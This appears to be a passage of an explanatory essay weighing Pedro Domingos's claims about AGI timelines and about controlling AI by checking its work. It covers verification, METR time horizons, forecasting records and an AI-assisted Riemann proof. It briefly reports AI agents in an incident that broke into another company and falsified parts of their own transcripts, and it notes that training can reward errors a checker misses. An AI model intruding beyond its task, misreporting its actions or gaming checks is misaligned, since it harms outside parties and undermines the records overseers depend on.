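So checking an answer is easier than finding one, and the gap needn't be exponential to help Domingos. But a safety check often has to cover many cases, whereas checking an answer to the puzzle means looking at a single combination. For example, to confirm that a program never deletes a user's files, one has to rule out every input that might make it do so. If the program takes 100 yes/no inputs, the checker has to cover about 10^30 cases. A proof can sometimes cover them all at once, and the AI could supply one with the program, to be run through the kind of proof checker that Cook recommends. Someone would still have to state the constraint formally, and nobody knows how to do that for "this plan will not start a war".

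Many other tasks lack quick checks too. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei lists what makes a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, they can check one in seconds and many at once, the check closely tracks quality, and it can rank solutions from better to worse. Multiplication easily meets these conditions, but an economic policy fails nearly all of them, since its effects take years to appear and economists will disagree about what caused them. Wei argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. This supports Domingos's case where checks work well. Where they don't, developers have to reward whatever looks good to the checker, so training can favour errors the checker misses.

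Writing an AI's goal doesn't guarantee control over it either. The London Futurists show notes include the "King Midas problem", in which a goal sounds attractive but proves dangerous when the AI achieves it. They also list two opposing precedents from evolution. Humans bred wolves into dogs that pose no threat to them, but humans also pursue goals contrary to their own genetic drives, such as inventing contraception even though evolution favoured people who had children.

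In the Hugging Face incident, people had set the agents' task, but the agents developed the sub-objective of breaking into another company while working on it. Investigators later reconstructed much of what happened, which supports Domingos's view that humans can check what AI systems do. But they did so only after the attack, and METR had over a thousand very long transcripts to read, so it had to "heavily delegate our analysis to often-unreliable AI agents". Some of the agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of their own transcripts.

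Domingos seems to expect checking to be a lot of work, since he speculated that it might one day be the full-time job of most humans. Each check could still be easy, but having that much checking to do would give a company or an army in a hurry a strong reason to skip some of it.

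## How has his view changed, and how has it held up?

Since at least 2018, Domingos has said that AI is much further from human intelligence than the excitement about it suggests. He has hardly changed that view, but he has stressed different reasons for it at different times.

### His statements from 2018 to 2025

In a September 2018 Scientific American article, "Our Digital Doubles", he compared AIs to savants, people who are brilliant at one thing and severely limited elsewhere. He expected AIs to stay that way "for the foreseeable future". He wrote that they lacked common sense, could easily make errors that a human never would, and were liable to take instructions too literally, delivering what people had asked for instead of what they wanted. Few people had heard of LLMs at the time, so he was describing AI in general.

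He went into far more detail in a 2021 podcast interview with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington. In the transcript, *The Hype, the Hope, and the Practical Realities of Artificial Intelligence*, he granted that deep learning (machine learning with large neural networks) was still producing real innovations, such as the transformer. But he thought that deep learning, at least as it existed then, had a ceiling "far below AGI". Getting past it would take techniques that nobody had invented, though he was sure they exist because the brain uses them.

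He refused to predict when human-level AI would arrive, and said anyone who made a confident prediction was "probably making it up". He said AI was still in its Galileo phase and would need "a hundred Newtons". But he also said a fairly simple learning algorithm might be found within ten years and get us "most of the way there", though it could then take a century to spread.

Two years later he sounded more certain. He put AGI a hundred years away, give or take a factor of ten, and compared the chance of it arriving within a decade to that of a lightning strike. The two interviews need not conflict, since a breakthrough within ten years might not produce AGI in that time. But the lightning comparison is the kind of confident prediction he had warned against.

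After that he talked more about money and hype. In November 2024 he told Casado that spending a trillion dollars on AGI would be a bad investment, and in February 2025 he wrote on X that OpenAI "has no idea how to get to AGI". That may well have been true, but it is weak evidence of when AGI will arrive, because inventors often don't know how to reach a goal until they have nearly reached it.

In April 2025 he gave an interview for Eye on A.I.'s *Can AI Ever Reach AGI?* (2025). According to the host's notes, he argued that creativity is easy and reliability is hard, and that reasoning by analogy may be the key to "Einstein-level breakthroughs". The notes also include a call for a radical unification of the five tribes. One of those tribes already uses reasoning by analogy, but in 2021 and 2023 he had said that the crucial techniques were still undiscovered. He may have become more hopeful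 about existing ideas, or the host may have left out the more pessimistic part.

In October 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, estimated that AGI was about a decade away. Domingos replied, "Wouldn't that be amazing?" He probably meant that ten years would be surprisingly fast, which fits his own figure of a hundred years. But his reply was a joke and gave no number, and someone who expected AGI in twenty years could have said the same.

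Throughout these years he said that AGI is not close and that today's deep learning won't achieve it. His argument that humans can control AI by checking its work also dates to the 2021 interview. He first emphasized the limits of deep learning, then the cost of scaling, and later reliability and analogy.

He made all of these remarks before the mathematical results of 2026, so they can't show what he thinks of those results or of agents that work on their own for days. He was still revising his paper on tensor logic in 2026, which suggests he hadn't given up on an alternative to today's methods. But that paper is about a programming language, not about what LLMs have achieved since he made these remarks.

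### What AI has done in the meantime

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how fast AI agents are improving. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. The longer a task takes people, the less often a model succeeds. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in expert working time, at which a model should succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a few minutes, or fail at it.

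In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. On this measure, ability has grown exponentially, whereas Domingos's joke about intelligence and the logarithm of compute implies slow, linear growth. However, nobody knows whether a task ten times as long requires ten times the intelligence.

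METR's estimate of the growth rate is more reliable than its estimates of the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the calculation while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The check also couldn't rule out that METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time too.

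Models remain weaker at tasks where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. AGI has therefore not arrived by Domingos's definition.

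Still, almost everyone who made numerical forecasts expected less progress than there was. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Critics had accused Todd of believing the hype when he argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but even he expected AI to score only 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 94% by September. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in predicting world events, did worst, along with the general public. Those who were too optimistic were mostly leaders of AI companies, and they were not far off. A reader who assumed that whatever they promised in six months would take six to eighteen would have predicted progress well.

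This is awkward for Domingos, since the notes for the April 2025 interview contrast "hype from tech leaders" with the real science. Those leaders may still be wrong about AGI, which is much harder to predict than next year's benchmark scores.

Todd's comparison also weakens some of the evidence for Domingos's view, the AAAI survey in which 76% doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. In another survey from around the same time, December 2024, over 1,000 published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. The two surveys had different respondents, but both groups came from the same profession, whose members plainly had a poor sense of what the current approaches could do.

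### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that "working with Claude" he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those Millennium problems. Yates (2026) reported the announcement that day in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes below any given number can stray from a known estimate.

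Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved that same statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. The proof took 167 years to find and about a day to check, which makes it an excellent example of Domingos's claim that checking is easier than solving.

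The proof gives less support to his view of LLMs. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge began with an easier setting and steered the work towards one where he might be able to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. So the LLM contributed to the idea as well as the routine work, although a human expert chose the direction.

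People can't yet learn much from the proof. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). A system that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis but can't explain the proof is still somewhat like a savant.

### Is this still scaling?

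It is hard to judge how well Domingos's view has held up, because today's systems are more than bigger versions of the LLMs of 2020. Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training makes the approaches that succeed more likely. They let the model write out long reasoning before it answers, and they give it tools, such as a web browser or a proof checker, and software that lets many copies work together for days.

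These additions are arguably the new ideas Domingos asked for. A proof checker is symbolic AI, so joining it to an LLM combines two of his tribes. In August 2026, a team at Anthropic set a group of Claude agents to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting a known proof so that Lean can check it. The agents finished in eleven days, working largely on their own. Humans occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. Without a checker to reject invalid steps, errors would probably have accumulated long before the end. Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that people now see this combination of machine learning and mathematical precision as the key to general intelligence.

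If that is right, it seems to support Domingos's modest claim but weaken his strong one, since reinforcement learning and proof checkers are both decades old.

The opposing argument is that all this is still a form of scaling. Todd lists four drivers of recent progress: training on text, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, and the software around agents. The first three all use more computation to get better answers, and the network in the middle is still an LLM. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, found that many of the advances in mathematics came from systems based on general-purpose LLMs with no special mathematical training. He added in May that the systems were mostly reusing techniques from the existing literature, but the Lean and Mathlib communities wrote in November of "the new ideas in this proof". On the opposing argument,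 an LLM that uses a proof checker is still doing the mathematics, just as a mathematician who uses one is.

Domingos would find it hard to count reinforcement learning as a new idea, because he regards it as mostly supervised learning in disguise. Supervised learning is the ordinary kind, in which a program learns from examples with the right answers attached. The mathematics gives him some support. If x is a question and y an answer, the two methods in their simplest forms adjust a model's parameters like this:

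supervised learning: change ∝ ∇ log p(y | x)

reinforcement learning: change ∝ r × ∇ log p(y | x)

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the answer, and ∇ marks the direction that raises its logarithm fastest. In supervised learning, someone supplies the answer y. In reinforcement learning, the model produces y itself, and r is the reward. Suppose a model attempts a problem 1,000 times and gets it right ten times, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The 990 failures then contribute nothing, which leaves supervised learning on the ten successes.

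But someone only had to recognise those ten answers, not write them, so a model can learn to solve problems that none of its teachers can solve. If checking is as much easier than solving as Domingos says, this is a very large advantage, and his own argument about control becomes a reason to expect a lot from reinforcement learning. The method also has a limit that fits his view better. A model learns nothing from a problem it never gets right, because it receives no reward, so it has to begin with problems it can sometimes solve.

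His opinion of reinforcement learning therefore leaves him in a difficult position. If it is only the old method under another name, then the old method went on to reach day-long software tasks, and the ceiling he described in 2021 must be much higher than most people would have guessed. If it is a real innovation, then LLM developers found a way to make progress without abandoning LLMs. He can still credit tools such as Lean, but that explains progress in mathematics better than in general programming, where there is usually no formal proof to check.

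Strictly speaking, the results of 2026 can't refute his modest claim, because the leading labs had stopped relying on scaling alone. That also makes the claim less interesting than it was. People now disagree about whether LLMs combined with known ideas are enough, and to argue that they aren't, Domingos needs his strong claim.

### Which of his expectations held

In 2021, Domingos correctly predicted that there would be no new "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest like those of earlier decades. He reasoned that AI now had real applications everywhere. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of $100 billion a year by Todd's figures, already more than superforecasters had expected for the end of the year. Domingos also predicted some disappointment along the way but gave no date.

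He told ITIF that white-collar work is easier for AI than blue-collar work, and this has held up well too. AI could do a day's programming before it could do a day's work on a building site. He also thought jobs would not simply disappear, because nearly every job has parts that AI can do and parts far beyond it. He has been right so far, since Todd finds no large effect on employment yet.

His view of partnerships between people and machines has a more mixed record. In 2021 he said that the real chess champions were teams of a human and a computer, and that the same would be true "across the board". This was doubtful even for chess, where programs had become so strong that a human partner could add very little. The Riemann proof fits his prediction, since Alpöge and Claude found it together, but in the Fermat project the agents did the mathematics without a human partner.

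His 2018 prediction that AIs would remain savants has held up worst. A savant has one narrow gift, but a single general-purpose model can now write software, discuss a contract and help with research mathematics, though AI abilities are still very uneven and models still make strange mistakes. LLMs are also usually good at working out what a person meant by a loosely worded request, which is much of what he said AI lacked. His April 2025 suggestion that analogy may be the key to Einstein-level breakthroughs also looks somewhat doubtful, because the Riemann proof is arguably a breakthrough of that rank and came without the new analogical methods he wants. He could reply that Claude reasons by analogy internally, but that would mean LLMs already have the ability they were supposed to lack.

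Many of his other claims can't be scored. The hundred years have barely begun, his remark about the trillion dollars can only be tested once someone builds AGI, and there is no way to count a hundred Newtons. The most important of these claims is that deep learning has a ceiling, but he gave no date for it and no level of ability except "far below AGI". METR's time horizons show no sign of a ceiling in software. Models' failures at designing evaluations might be a sign of one, or models might learn to do that next.
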